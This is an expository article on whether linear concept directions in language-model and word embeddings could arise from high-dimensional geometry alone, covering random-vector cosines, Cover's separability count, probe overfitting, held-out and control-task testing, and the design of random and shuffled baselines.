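# Could linear concept directions arise from high-dimensional geometry alone? Random and shuffled baselines, and what they show

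## Concept directions and what high dimension does to random vectors

A neural network that handles language or images turns each word, sentence or picture into a vector, an ordered list of numbers with a few hundred entries in small models and several thousand in large ones. Many studies report that a human concept, such as "animal", "female" or "plural", corresponds to one direction in the space of these vectors, so that items with the attribute lie further along that direction than items without it. The claim that models represent many meaningful concepts in this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) found two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. It also lists concepts that models store in other shapes, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle, so the hypothesis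 is best read as a claim about many concepts, not all.

The evidence for a concept direction is usually an angle between two vectors, or a score for how well a flat boundary separates two groups of points. But angles between random vectors are much more regular in thousands of dimensions than in two or three, so a regularity in the measurements may come from the concept or from the geometry of the space.

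### Embeddings and the example of gender

An embedding is the vector that a model assigns to an input. In word2vec, a system from 2013, each word has one fixed embedding, learned from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. A language model instead computes a new vector for each position in a text at each layer, and "embedding" here covers these internal activations too. The model also has an unembedding vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) that it can output. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) write the model's final step as making the probability of token y proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)), where λ is the embedding of the text so far and γ(y) is the unembedding of y. A concept can have a direction among the embeddings, among the unembeddings, or in both.

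Gender in word vectors is the standard example. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) took 300-dimensional word2vec embeddings trained on Google News articles, scaled each to length 1, and subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she". The difference between the vectors of two items that differ in one attribute is called an offset. They asked crowdworkers for words that are female or male by definition, such as "waitress", and checked whether each word's vector was closer to "she" or to "he". For vectors of length 1, this is the same as checking the sign of the word's inner product with the offset. This method classified 92% of 100 such words correctly, but only 75% when "Mary" and "John" replaced "she" and "he". The positions of occupation words along the she–he offset also had a correlation of 0.51 with crowdworkers'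 ratings of how stereotypically female or male each occupation is.

Bolukbasi and colleagues report that differences such as "grandmother" minus "grandfather" and "gal" minus "guy" are not parallel in practice, though they would be equal if gender were a perfectly clean direction. Different pairs carry different associations, words have several senses (one can grandfather a regulation), and word counts in any finite text are noisy. The researchers therefore computed the principal components (the directions of greatest variation) of ten such differences, and one component accounted for most of the variance. For comparison, they drew ten random unit vectors in 300 dimensions and repeated the draw 1,000 times. The variance of the random vectors declined much more gradually from one component to the next.

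A single offset reflects every peculiarity of its two words, so researchers often prefer an estimate that pools many items. The difference-of-means direction is the mean embedding of items with the attribute minus the mean embedding of items without it. It needs no matched pairs, though where pairs exist it equals the average of their offsets. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a label from embeddings. Training finds weights w and a threshold such that w·h exceeds the threshold for embeddings h of items with the attribute, and the direction of w serves as the concept direction.

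These procedures can return quite different vectors for one concept. If the French text in a collection is disproportionately about men, a probe for French may use gender as a clue, as Park and colleagues point out, and the difference of means will contain a gender component for the same reason. An offset between two sentences that differ only in language will not contain one. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, identify a deeper mismatch in how offsets and probes change when the space is rescaled. If one axis is stretched tenfold, the component of any offset along that axis grows tenfold, while the probe's weight on it has to shrink to a tenth for the probe to return the same scores. Although both are lists of d numbers, an offset is a displacement and a probe is a rule for measuring, so a cosine between them is meaningful only after someone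 has chosen a unit for each axis.

### Four claims about a direction

A researcher who reports a direction for gender may have established any of the following.

- Separation: a threshold on the position along the direction divides items with the attribute from items without it.
- Parallel offsets: the differences for one concept, such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man", point the same way.
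- Intervention: adding a multiple of the direction to an embedding changes the model's output in the respect that the concept names, and ideally in no other.
- Orthogonality: the directions of unrelated concepts stand at right angles to each other.

Park and colleagues treat parallel offsets, separation and intervention as three readings of the hypothesis and prove links between them. For example, if every unembedding offset for gender is an exact positive multiple of one vector, the inner product of that vector with the context embedding equals the log-odds of "queen" against "king" times a positive factor that depends on the pair. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the same strict definition of a linearly encoded concept. Real offsets, including those of the ten gender pairs, meet this definition only roughly. Lee and colleagues also note that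 the proofs cover only a model's last layer.

When offsets are not exactly parallel, a single direction can order every word pair correctly even if the offsets are far from parallel. Suppose each gender offset, the vector from the male word to the female word, consists of one unit along a common direction g and three units in a direction perpendicular to g and specific to that pair. The female word then lies further along g than the male word in every pair, so g orders all the pairs correctly. Yet if the perpendicular parts are unrelated across pairs, the typical cosine between two offsets is only 1/10.

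Training does not determine the angle between two concept directions. Multiplying all unembeddings by an invertible matrix and all embeddings by its inverse transpose can change these angles without changing any output probability. Exactly parallel directions stay parallel, but right angles and the cosines used to measure approximate parallelism are generally not preserved. Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed, as gender and language can in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". They choose an inner product, which determines what counts as a right angle, so that causally separable concepts are orthogonal by definition. In practice, they compute this inner product from the covariance of the unembeddings across the vocabulary. This computation uses no concept labels, so a measured angle could still have been far from 90 degrees.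 How much an angle near 90 degrees means depends on the angle two arbitrary vectors would have.

### The angle between two random vectors

If two vectors u and v of length 1 are drawn independently, each equally likely to point in any direction in d dimensions, their cosine has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. The cosine is their inner product, which does not change when the whole space is rotated, so we can rotate v onto the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of u. That coordinate is as likely to be negative as positive, so its mean is 0. The squares of all d coordinates of u add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/d, which is therefore the variance of the cosine. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) gives this argument for an embedding space of 384 dimensions, where the cosine typically has a magnitude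 of about 0.05.

Larger cosines between random vectors become improbable very quickly. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give a short proof for vectors whose entries are independently +1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability. The cosine between two such vectors is the average of d independent terms, each +1 or −1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, the probability that its absolute value exceeds ε is at most 2·exp(−dε²/2). The same bound holds for directions drawn uniformly from the sphere.

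In three dimensions, the cosine of two random directions is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, so its absolute value exceeds 0.2 80% of the time. The figures below are for the 300 dimensions of the gender example and for three sizes common in language models.

| Dimension d | Standard deviation of the cosine | A cosine of 0.2, in standard deviations | Upper bound on the probability of exceeding 0.2 in size |
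|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.058 | 3.5 | 5 in 1,000 |
| 768 | 0.036 | 5.5 | 4 in 10 million |
| 2,048 | 0.022 | 9.1 | 3 in 10¹⁸ |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 12.8 | 5 in 10³⁶ |

At d = 2,048, a cosine of 0.2 between two directions fixed in advance is nine standard deviations from the average for random vectors, which is too far to attribute to chance, even though the angle between them is 78 degrees. A cosine of 0.02 is typical of two random vectors, so it is not evidence that a model has learned to keep two concepts apart.

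The number of comparisons also matters. Bolukbasi and colleagues kept 26,377 words, which form about 348 million pairs. Among 26,377 random vectors in 300 dimensions, well over 100,000 pairs would have a cosine above 0.2 in absolute value. A researcher who searches a collection for its largest cosine should therefore compare it with the largest among equally many random vectors, rather than with the distribution for a single random pair.

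Near-orthogonality is one case of concentration of measure, the tendency of lengths, angles and averages of random vectors to cluster tightly around fixed values as dimension grows. *Navigational Thinking as an Emerging Paradigm of Computer Science* (2026) credits the idea to Milman (1971) and its development to Ledoux (2001). For example, a vector with d independent entries from a standard normal distribution has a length close to √d, and the spread does not grow with d. At d = 4,096, the length is 64, give or take about 0.7. In *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, Lopez Fune (2026) derives that the average distance between two random points also grows as √d while its standard deviation stays bounded. The relative variation therefore shrinks as 1/√d, and all the points end up at roughly the same distance from one another.

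### How many directions fit

A space of d dimensions has room for exactly d mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more if they only need to be nearly perpendicular. Among m of the random sign vectors from the proof above, there are fewer than m²/2 pairs. Each pair has a cosine above μ in absolute value with probability at most 2·exp(−dμ²/2), so the probability that any pair does is at most m²·exp(−dμ²/2). At d = 4,096, this gives at least even odds that some 20,000 random vectors have all their pairwise cosines below 0.1 in absolute value. With a tolerance of 0.2, the number rises to about 4 × 10¹⁷. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984), which shows that points can be mapped into fewer dimensions while roughly preserving the distances between them, rests on the same exponential growth.

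Optimised placement can fit more directions within a given tolerance than random placement. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, used an optimiser to push sets of vectors apart and fitted a formula to the results. For Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta with 4,096 dimensions, and a tolerance of 0.0645, this formula gives a capacity of about 40 million directions, compared with 277 from a formula fitted to random vectors. The larger figure is a long extrapolation, because the optimised sets held at most 32,000 vectors each.

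Guha also argues that training itself packs vectors far more tightly than chance does, but this inference is doubtful. It rests on the model fitting a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens where the random formula allows 277 vectors at a tolerance of 0.0645. That tolerance is the mean of the pairwise cosines between the model's token embeddings plus two standard deviations, so some pairs exceed it by design, whereas the packing formulas permit none. The same calculation for random vectors in 4,096 dimensions would give 0.031, about half the trained model's value, so by this measure the trained embeddings are further from orthogonal than random ones.

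For stored directions to be useful, it must also be possible to read the features back from the embedding. Garg and colleagues model an embedding as a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by the strength of its feature, with at most k of the m features active at once. The inner product of the embedding with a feature's probe vector gives that feature's strength plus some interference from each of the other active features. If every overlap is below ε/k, the total interference is below ε, and the pair-counting argument with this tolerance shows that a dimension of order k² log m suffices. Garg and colleagues also prove that a dimension of order (k²/log k)·log(m/k) is necessary, so the random construction is close to the best possible for linear reading. A non-linear decoder needs a dimension of only order k log(m/k). In both cases, the number of features can grow exponentially with the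 dimension, provided that few are active at a time.

Features can be readable without having orthogonal directions. Each probe must be nearly perpendicular to the vectors of the other features. Garg and colleagues start from nearly orthogonal vectors, add one large common vector to all the feature vectors, and add a different one, nearly perpendicular to the first, to all the probes. The feature vectors then all point in nearly the same direction, and the probes all point in nearly the same different direction, but every feature remains readable. If all the vectors are restricted to a length of about 1, the directions must again be nearly orthogonal.

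None of this shows which concepts a model stores. The construction begins with random vectors, which can be assigned to features in any order, so the guarantees still hold if the vectors for "French" and "plural" are swapped. They also hold for arbitrary groupings of text that nobody would call concepts. *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) concludes from near-orthogonality that "the space does not need to learn how to keep concepts apart". This is fair as a remark about overlap, because a random assignment already keeps overlap small. But for a gender direction to exist, thousands of different sentences about women must receive embeddings with something in common, and no property of an empty space produces that. Guha similarly cautions that the capacity figure bounds what is geometrically possible but doesn't show how much of that capacity a model uses.

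### The geometric explanation and two rivals

The geometric explanation is that a measured result would also appear in random vectors of the same number and dimension, with meaningless labels. Suppose a study reports a statistic T, such as a probe's accuracy or the mean cosine between offsets, computed from n labeled embeddings in d dimensions. We can test the explanation by replacing the embeddings with n random vectors in d dimensions, drawn without regard to the labels, computing T again, and repeating this many times. If the reported value is typical of the random values, sample size and dimension are enough to account for it. If it lies far outside their range, something else contributes to the result. The explanation applies to a particular statistic, so it can be right about one result in a study and wrong about another.

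High-dimensional geometry correctly predicts the orthogonality of unrelated concepts without reference to their meaning. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection to the paper by Park and colleagues and to a later paper on hierarchies of concepts. It mainly argues that the structures described in those papers occur "practically everywhere, even at places they should not". Lee and colleagues likewise write that the near-orthogonality of random concepts weakened the original claims.

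Offsets between separate pairs of random vectors are themselves random, with cosines scattered around zero, so consistently positive cosines between offsets count against the geometric explanation. Whether that explanation predicts separation depends on the number of items relative to d and on whether the test uses held-out items, which played no part in estimating the direction. The geometric explanation also implies that intervening on a random direction would work as well as intervening on the concept's own. But a random direction is a weak baseline, because its squared cosine with any fixed direction averages 1/d, or about 0.02% at d = 4,096. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) accordingly describes the effect of deleting random directions as a measure of dimensionality and not of concept structure.

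Even after high-dimensional geometry is ruled out, an apparent concept direction may reflect the uneven shape of the embedding cloud rather than a representation of the concept. The derivations above assume vectors centred on zero with equal spread along every axis, but real embeddings often violate both assumptions, a property called anisotropy. In the experiments of *Context Is King* (2026), the average embeddings of different entities shared a dominant direction, and neighbouring pairs in the tested ordering had a mean cosine of 0.986, barely different from that of other pairs. Guha's survey of dozens of open models found many whose token cosines cluster near zero, but also a group, mostly smaller models, with mean cosines between roughly 0.1 and 0.9. Two unrelated words in such a model have a large positive cosine because of anisotropy rather than their meaning or the dimension of the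 space. Lopez Fune isolates the effect in simulations by running every measurement on raw vectors and again after centring each coordinate and scaling it to unit variance.

The other rival explanation is that a direction may record which words tend to occur together in the training data. Lee and colleagues review a study by Merullo and colleagues (2025) that found linear structure in GPT-J and OLMo 7B for relations whose terms often co-occur, such as country and capital, but not for those whose terms co-occur less often, such as company and chief executive. Dimension cannot account for this difference, because each model represents both relations in the same space.

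## Why a linear classifier can succeed on meaningless labels, and where it fails

High dimension alone can produce separation more easily than any other property claimed for a concept direction. Suppose a researcher labels each of 500 sentences by coin toss and trains a linear probe on their 768-dimensional embeddings. The probe can classify all 500 sentences correctly, even though the labels are meaningless. On new sentences with new coin tosses, it will be right about half the time.

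### How many labellings a flat boundary can separate

In 1965 Thomas Cover, an information theorist, counted the labellings that a flat boundary can separate. There are 2ⁿ ways to mark each of n points as positive or negative. A labelling is linearly separable if some weight vector w gives w·h > 0 for every positive point h and w·h < 0 for every negative one. If the points are in general position, meaning that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent, the number of separable labellings in d dimensions is

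C(n, d) = 2 × [the sum over k from 0 to d − 1 of (n − 1 choose k)].

When n is at most d, this comes to 2ⁿ, so every labelling is separable. We can also show this directly. If each label y is +1 or −1, any w with w·h = y at every point separates the two classes. These conditions are n independent linear equations in d unknowns, so such a w exists whatever the labels are.

For larger n, the proof adds one point at a time, as *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) explains. Each separable labelling of n points extends to the new point in at least one way, and in two ways only if some separating boundary can pass through the new point, because a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point reduces the dimension by one, so C(n, d − 1) labellings extend in two ways. Hence C(n + 1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d − 1), and applying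 this repeatedly from a single point gives the formula. For four points in the plane, it gives 8 separable labellings out of 16.

The probability that a random labelling is separable is C(n, d)/2ⁿ. This equals the probability that n − 1 fair coin tosses give fewer than d heads, so it is exactly one half at n = 2d and falls steeply as n increases further. At d = 768, a boundary can separate 99.99% of the labellings of 1,400 points, half of those of 1,536 points, and about 3 in 100,000 of those of 1,700 points. Mehlig (2019) also shows in *Artifical Neural Networks* that if points with random labels are added one at a time, a boundary can separate 2d of them on average before the first failure. *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues, 2024) mentions that physicists sometimes call this limit of two points per dimension the Gardner capacity.

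Cover's boundaries pass through the origin, whereas most probes have a free threshold. The threshold acts as an extra coordinate that equals 1 for every embedding, so d + 1 replaces d. The upper bound in *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) has this form.

### Low-dimensional data and rare categories

Real embeddings may not be in general position. If they all lie in a k-dimensional subspace, Cover's formula applies with k in place of d, according to *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020). Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, extend the count to data that lie on several low-dimensional pieces. They define the separation capacity as the number of points beyond which most labellings are not separable, and show that it is twice the smallest number of linear dimensions that any piece spans.

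A piece can span many more dimensions than its intrinsic dimension, which is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. A curve has intrinsic dimension 1, but it can span the whole space if it keeps bending in new directions. Points on such a curve are as easy to separate under arbitrary labels as points scattered throughout the space. A probe can therefore succeed on meaningless labels even when the data has low intrinsic dimension.

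Cover's count also understates how easily a rare category separates from everything else, because most of the 2ⁿ labellings divide the points roughly in half. In 2017, Gorban and Tyukin proved a stochastic separation theorem for the extreme case of a category with one member. As Zhang (2026) summarises it in *Stochastic Separability of Embedding Manifolds*, if points are drawn independently from a distribution with independent, symmetric coordinates and bounded variance, a flat boundary almost certainly separates any one point from all the others when the dimension is high enough. Grechuk and colleagues extended the result in 2021 to wider families of distributions, including mixtures and clustered data.

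A linear classifier can separate one random vector of length 1 from the others by using that vector as its weights. The vector's inner product with itself is 1, and with the others it is close to 0. At d = 768, by Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a given other point scores above 0.5 is less than 1 in 10⁴¹. This method can therefore work even when the number of points grows exponentially with d, far past Cover's limit of 2d.

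The same method works for small groups. If we pick 20 vectors at random from 26,000 random vectors in 2,048 dimensions and use their sum as the weight vector, a threshold of 0.5 separates the 20 from all the rest in more than 99% of draws. So when a direction is estimated from 20 words in a category and then separates those same 20 words from the rest of a large vocabulary, its success is expected from geometry alone.

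### The gap between two random groups

Many published concept directions are differences of means, which involve no search for a boundary. They separate meaningless groups too, and a short calculation shows how widely. Suppose the embeddings have the same spread (standard deviation) s in every direction, and a shuffle splits n of them into two equal groups. Each group mean averages n/2 vectors, so each of its coordinates has variance 2s²/n. Each coordinate of the difference between the two means then has variance 4s²/n, and the squared length of the difference, summed over d coordinates, is close to 4ds²/n. The gap between the groups along the estimated direction is equal to this length:

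gap ≈ s × √(4d/n).

At d = 2,048 and n = 200, the gap between the group means is 6.4s. The spread within each group along the direction is still about s, so a threshold halfway between the means lies 3.2s from each and sorts 99.9% of the points correctly. A histogram would show two clearly separate humps.

The separation arises because each point pulls its own group's mean slightly towards itself. The pull is small in any one coordinate, but it adds up over all 2,048. A held-out point was not used to compute either mean, so its position along the direction is unrelated to its label, and the expected gap between held-out groups is zero. With 200 held-out points, the gap that arises by chance is typically 0.14s, and accuracy is within a few percentage points of 50%.

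Held-out testing is necessary because the gap between the groups in the training data hardly depends on whether they really differ. If their true means are 2s apart, the training gap rises only from 6.4s to 6.7s, because the squared lengths of the real difference and the noise add up. The held-out gap rises from zero to 0.6s, which 200 points are enough to detect. The held-out accuracy is 62%, below the 84% that the best direction would give, because the training sample is small. With 20,000 training points, the estimated direction would reach 83%.

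Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, measured this inflation in simulated data with 768 dimensions, 300 points and no true difference between the classes. When they used the same points to estimate both the direction and the separation, the estimated separation was 3.24 spreads, close to the 3.2 that the formula above gives. They then estimated the difference between the means separately on each half of the data and took the inner product of the two estimates, weighted by the inverse covariance. The noise in the two halves is unrelated, so it mostly cancels, and the estimated separation fell to 0.50.

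For anisotropic embeddings, the effective dimension replaces d in the formula. It equals (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal axes. In a 2,048-dimensional cloud with an effective dimension of 50, the gap between two random groups of 100 points is only one spread. Anisotropy does less to stop a trained probe from fitting random labels. Cover's count ignores how widely the points spread along each axis, so a probe can still use directions with very little variance unless its training penalises large weights.

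### Random labels on language-model embeddings

Hai and Li also ran the random-label test on real models: GPT-2 in four sizes, BERT and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, all old by 2026 standards. They gave random labels to sentences that mention no demographic group and trained linear and non-linear classifiers to predict them. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On held-out sentences, none of the 72 tests found a signal, and every AUC was within 0.069 of 0.5.

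In another experiment, Hai and Li mixed real and random labels. In samples of 300 sentences, 30% contained a word for a group, such as "man" or "woman", and had the matching label. The other 70% contained no such word and had random labels. The AUC on the training sentences stayed close to 1, as Cover's theorem predicts for 300 points in 768 or more dimensions, even though the sentences with group words had an estimated intrinsic dimension of only about 4 to 7. On held-out sentences, the AUC was between 0.67 and 0.73.

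No classifier could do much better than that on such a mixture. If we draw one positive and one negative sentence, both name a group with probability 0.09 and exactly one does with probability 0.42. An ideal probe ranks all of these pairs correctly. Neither sentence names a group with probability 0.49, and the probe can then only guess, so it ranks half of those pairs correctly. The best possible AUC is therefore 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245 = 0.755. The held-out score is close to this limit, but we couldn't tell from the training score that most of the labels were noise.

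Random labels give a held-out AUC of 0.5 on average, but individual results vary. With 150 items in each class and a direction fixed in advance, the standard deviation is 0.033, so an AUC of 0.55 is not unusual. Cross-validation, which holds out each part of the data in turn, widens this spread because the training sets overlap. In simulations with no signal, Hai and Li found that the spread was 17% to 31% wider than the textbook formula implies. When they split the same data in five different ways and treated the results as independent, they got false positives 22% to 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

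A chance-level result does not prove that the concept is absent either. Hai and Li calculate that a sample of 300 sentences cannot reliably reveal even a perfectly separable group if fewer than about 5% of the sentences mention it.

### Accuracy along a random direction

So far the direction came from the labelled points. A direction drawn at random usually misses even a large, real difference between classes. Suppose two classes differ by 6s along one direction in d = 2,048 dimensions, with spread s in every direction. A threshold halfway between the classes along that direction sorts 99.9% of the points correctly. A random direction has a typical cosine of 1/√d with the true one, so the gap along it is only 6s/√2,048, or 0.13s, and the best threshold sorts about 53% correctly. The best of a million random directions would still sort only about 63% correctly.

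The table gives typical values for d = 2,048 and 200 training points, with the gap in units of s followed by the accuracy.

| True difference | Estimated direction, training points | Estimated direction, held-out points | Random direction | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4, 99.9% | 0, 50% | 0, 50% | 0, 50% |
| 2s | 6.7, over 99.9% | 0.6, 62% | 0.04, 51% | 2, 84% |
| 6s | 8.8, over 99.9% | 4.1, 98% | 0.13, 53% | 6, 99.9% |

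In high dimensions, it is easy to fit a direction that separates a given set of points, but a random direction is very unlikely to separate them. A held-out accuracy of 98%, compared with 53% for random directions, is therefore little evidence that the labels are meaningful, because a classifier trained on almost any real difference between two groups of items would also beat random directions.

Random directions separate the classes better when the spread is uneven across axes. Along a random direction in d dimensions, the gap between the class means is typically D/√d, where D is the full distance between them. The typical spread is √(V/d), where V is the variance summed over all axes, so the ratio of gap to spread is D/√V. If every axis has the same spread s, then V = ds² and the ratio shrinks as d grows. If a few axes hold nearly all the variance, V can stay small even with thousands of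 dimensions, and a random direction may then separate the classes noticeably.

Zhang bases a separability theorem for two classes on this kind of uneven spread. Each class forms a cloud around a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, as images of one object in different poses might. Zhang assumes that the coordinates are independent, that the total variance of each class stays bounded as the dimension grows, that the class means differ, and that the direction of projection is not perpendicular to the difference between the means. Along most directions, each class then projects into a narrow band around its own mean, and Zhang concludes that the bands separate once the dimension is high enough.

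The theorem does not extend Cover's result to meaningless labels, because it assumes that the class means differ, and two random halves of one collection have the same expected mean. It is also doubtful that more dimensions are enough. For a random direction, the gap between the bands and their width shrink in the same proportion, so adding dimensions doesn't help unless the distance between the means grows too. Zhang acknowledges that a uniformly random direction is nearly perpendicular to the difference of the means, and recommends starting from that difference and adding some noise. But the concentration argument covers only random directions, and the spread along the difference itself may stay large in any number of dimensions.

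### Words that appear in both training and test items

Held-out testing protects against meaningless labels only if the held-out items are really new. Suppose 200 words each appear in ten sentences, half of the words are randomly given one label and the rest another, and every sentence takes the label of its word. If half of the variance of the 2,048-dimensional embeddings comes from the word and half from the rest of the sentence, a difference of means estimated from nine sentences per word will classify the tenth with about 98% accuracy. This happens because the test sentences reuse the training words, and the direction contains a trace of each of those words. On sentences with new words, the accuracy is 50%.

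Hewitt and Liang turned this weakness into a test in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Suppose a probe is trained to identify parts of speech. For the control task, each word type (a distinct word, however often it occurs) gets a random label that stays the same at every occurrence, and a second probe of the same design is trained to predict these labels. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. In the 200-word example, a probe that scored 99% on a real attribute would have a selectivity of only one percentage point, so its accuracy would be weak evidence that the embeddings represent the attribute as such.

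When selectivity is low, the score can't be used to distinguish a general direction from a memorised list, and the embeddings may still encode the attribute. Selectivity also depends on the size of the experiment. In 2,048 dimensions, a linear probe can fit almost any assignment of two labels to a few hundred words, but it can no longer fit most random assignments perfectly once there are more than about 4,100 distinct words. Control accuracy then tends to fall and selectivity to rise, even if the embeddings are the same. Selectivity scores are therefore comparable only between experiments with similar numbers of words, training items and dimensions.

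Hai and Li's main experiment shows how hard it is to exclude shared words. They placed markers for gender, race, religion or age in 340 contexts, each combining a sentence frame with a profession, trait or activity. In cross-validation, they kept each context entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. When every sentence contained a marker, the held-out AUC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. But each attribute had only eight pairs of markers, and the same markers occurred in both sets, so a probe that had learned a list of sixteen markers would score just as well. Showing that "woman" and other female markers share a direction would require testing the probe on markers absent from the training set.

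The same problem affects their finding that sentences without a gender marker still encode occupational stereotypes. They labelled 160 such sentences by whether the profession is mostly male or mostly female in US labour statistics, and probes trained on these labels reached a held-out AUC of 1.000 in every model. But there were only 16 professions, and the grouping that Hai and Li describe allows the same profession to appear in both training and test sentences, with different frames. Probes would probably score as high if each profession were labelled at random, and a control task with labels shuffled across professions would show whether they do.

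Shared templates had less effect on whether the probes succeeded. When Hai and Li let the same contexts appear in both the training and test sets, the AUC rose by at most 0.011, because each context occurred equally often with both labels and so did not help predict which one was correct. They caution that ordinary text is not guaranteed to be balanced this way. For instance, if most sentences about nurses in a collection are about women, a probe can learn the topic instead of the gender.

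Templates inflated the apparent separation between the classes. Hai and Li had a language model paraphrase the sentences and kept 208 pairs that still contained the markers. The AUC stayed between 0.984 and 1.000 in the three models they tested, but the separation fell from 18.8 to 7.6 spreads for age in the smallest GPT-2 model, and from 8.3 to 2.8 for gender in Qwen2.5-7B. Repetitive sentences vary little within each class, so the same distance between the means equals more spreads.

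### Attributes that vary along with the concept

Even on entirely new words and sentences, a probe may succeed by reading an attribute that merely accompanies the concept. Shuffling the labels cannot expose this, because it breaks their link to both the attribute and the concept. For example, a probe for French that used gender as a clue would easily beat a shuffled baseline.

Gender and occupation are entangled in this way. Hai and Li applied their probes, trained on sentences with gender markers, to the 160 sentences about professions, which had none. The scores predicted each profession's gender stereotype with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.87, depending on the model. Professions appearing in both sets of sentences cannot explain this result, because the training sentences paired each profession equally with male and female markers. The result fits the earlier finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues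 that occupations line up along the she–he offset according to their stereotypes.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the reported p-values suggest, because they treat all 160 sentences as independent. If the ten sentences about each profession receive similar scores, there are effectively 16 items, and the AUC would have a standard deviation of about 0.15 by chance. The six AUCs would then be between 1.3 and 2.5 standard deviations above 0.5.

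A more direct check is to train the probe on data where two attributes are correlated and test it on data where they are not. Hai and Li resampled their training sentences to correlate gender labels with whether the sentence was about a profession or a trait, then tested on a balanced set. The held-out AUC fell from 0.699 with no correlation to 0.615 at a correlation of 0.8. The size of the drop is uncertain, because each value came from a single resampling and the score at a correlation of 0.2 was slightly higher than with none. The drop appeared only in the mixture where most sentences had no gender marker. When every sentence had one, the AUC stayed at its ceiling.

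## How random and shuffled baselines are built, and what each can rule out

Every baseline preserves some properties of the real measurement and destroys others. If the real result falls outside the baseline's range, the preserved properties alone cannot explain it. Shuffling the labels, for example, does not reveal whether a probe detects topic instead of gender, and almost any trained probe beats a random direction. The table lists nine baselines for concept directions.

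| Baseline | What it preserves | What it destroys | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions drawn uniformly | The dimension | Any relation to the embeddings, including their uneven spread | Dimension alone does not produce the result |
| Covariance-matched directions | The dimension and the variance along each axis | Any relation to the labels | Uneven spread does not produce it either |
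| Random directions inside the top principal components | The subspace where embeddings vary most | The position of the concept direction in that subspace | The direction does better than others with high variance |
| Shuffled labels | The embeddings, the group sizes and the estimation method | The link between items and labels | The labels are related to the embeddings, perhaps through another attribute |
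| Shuffled embeddings | The whole cloud of vectors, and any words that several concepts share | Which word has which vector | The result depends on where the model places particular words |
| Randomly re-paired items | Both groups of words and their means | Which word is whose partner | Matched pairs matter beyond the difference between the groups |
| Randomly flipped signs of offsets | The length of each offset and the line it lies on | Which end of the line has the attribute | The offsets agree on which way the attribute points |
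| Made-up concepts | Real words, group sizes and the estimation method | The common meaning of each group | The result requires a meaningful grouping |
| Untrained networks | The architecture and the input text | Everything learned | Training contributes to the result |

When the statistic is an angle, uniformly random directions are the easiest baseline to beat. If 50 of 4,096 axes hold nearly all the variance, a uniformly random direction has only about 1% of its squared length along those axes, so it overlaps little with any direction estimated from data. A random direction within the span of those axes is a much harder baseline to beat.

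Re-pairing for gender produces offsets such as "queen" minus "uncle". These still contain the average difference between female and male words, so their mean cosine is above zero if the groups differ at all. The mean cosine for real pairs has to exceed that value to show that the matching matters. Flipping signs keeps each pair together and changes only the order of subtraction, so "queen" minus "king" becomes "king" minus "queen". With few pairs, the average of the flipped offsets can still overlap the real direction.

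A real effect may also fail to beat a baseline that preserves it. For example, gender could well be one of the directions of greatest variance among words for people. Many random directions within the top components would then partly separate words for women from words for men, and the gender direction might beat them only narrowly. The narrow margin would reflect how prominent gender is in the data, and wouldn't show that the direction is an artefact.

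### Uneven spread and effective dimension

The rule that random cosines have a standard deviation of 1/√d assumes equal spread along every axis. For an uneven cloud, the typical cosine depends on the variances λ along the principal axes. If the cloud is centred on zero, the inner product of two independent embeddings is the sum of the products of their coordinates along these axes. Each product has mean 0 and variance λ², so the inner product has variance Σλ². Each embedding has a squared length of about Σλ, so the squared cosine is typically about Σλ²/(Σλ)². This is 1/d_eff, where d_eff is the effective dimension from the previous section, so the cosine has a standard deviation of about 1/√d_eff. If m axes have equal variance and the rest have none, d_eff is m, so it equals d when all d variances are equal.

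Suppose a study finds a cosine of 0.3 between two concept directions in a model with 4,096 dimensions. If random directions are distributed uniformly, the standard deviation of the cosine is 1/64, or 0.0156, so the result is 19 standard deviations from zero. If the effective dimension is only 50, the standard deviation is 0.14, and the same cosine is about 2 standard deviations from zero. Roughly 3% of random pairs would then have a cosine at least that large in absolute value, so the result is weak evidence if the study tested only that pair, and no evidence if the pair was the best of a hundred.

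Embeddings with an effective dimension of 50 can still vary along thousands of directions. For example, the effective dimension is about 50 when one of 4,096 principal axes holds 14% of the variance and the others share the rest equally. The formula is only approximate in that case. It gives a standard deviation of 0.14 for the cosines, but the true value is about 0.12, because vectors that lie far along the dominant axis are also longer than average. A researcher can avoid the approximation by drawing random directions and measuring their cosines. To draw a covariance-matched direction, the researcher draws a standard normal number for each principal axis, multiplies it by the square root of that axis's variance, and adds up the axes weighted by these products.

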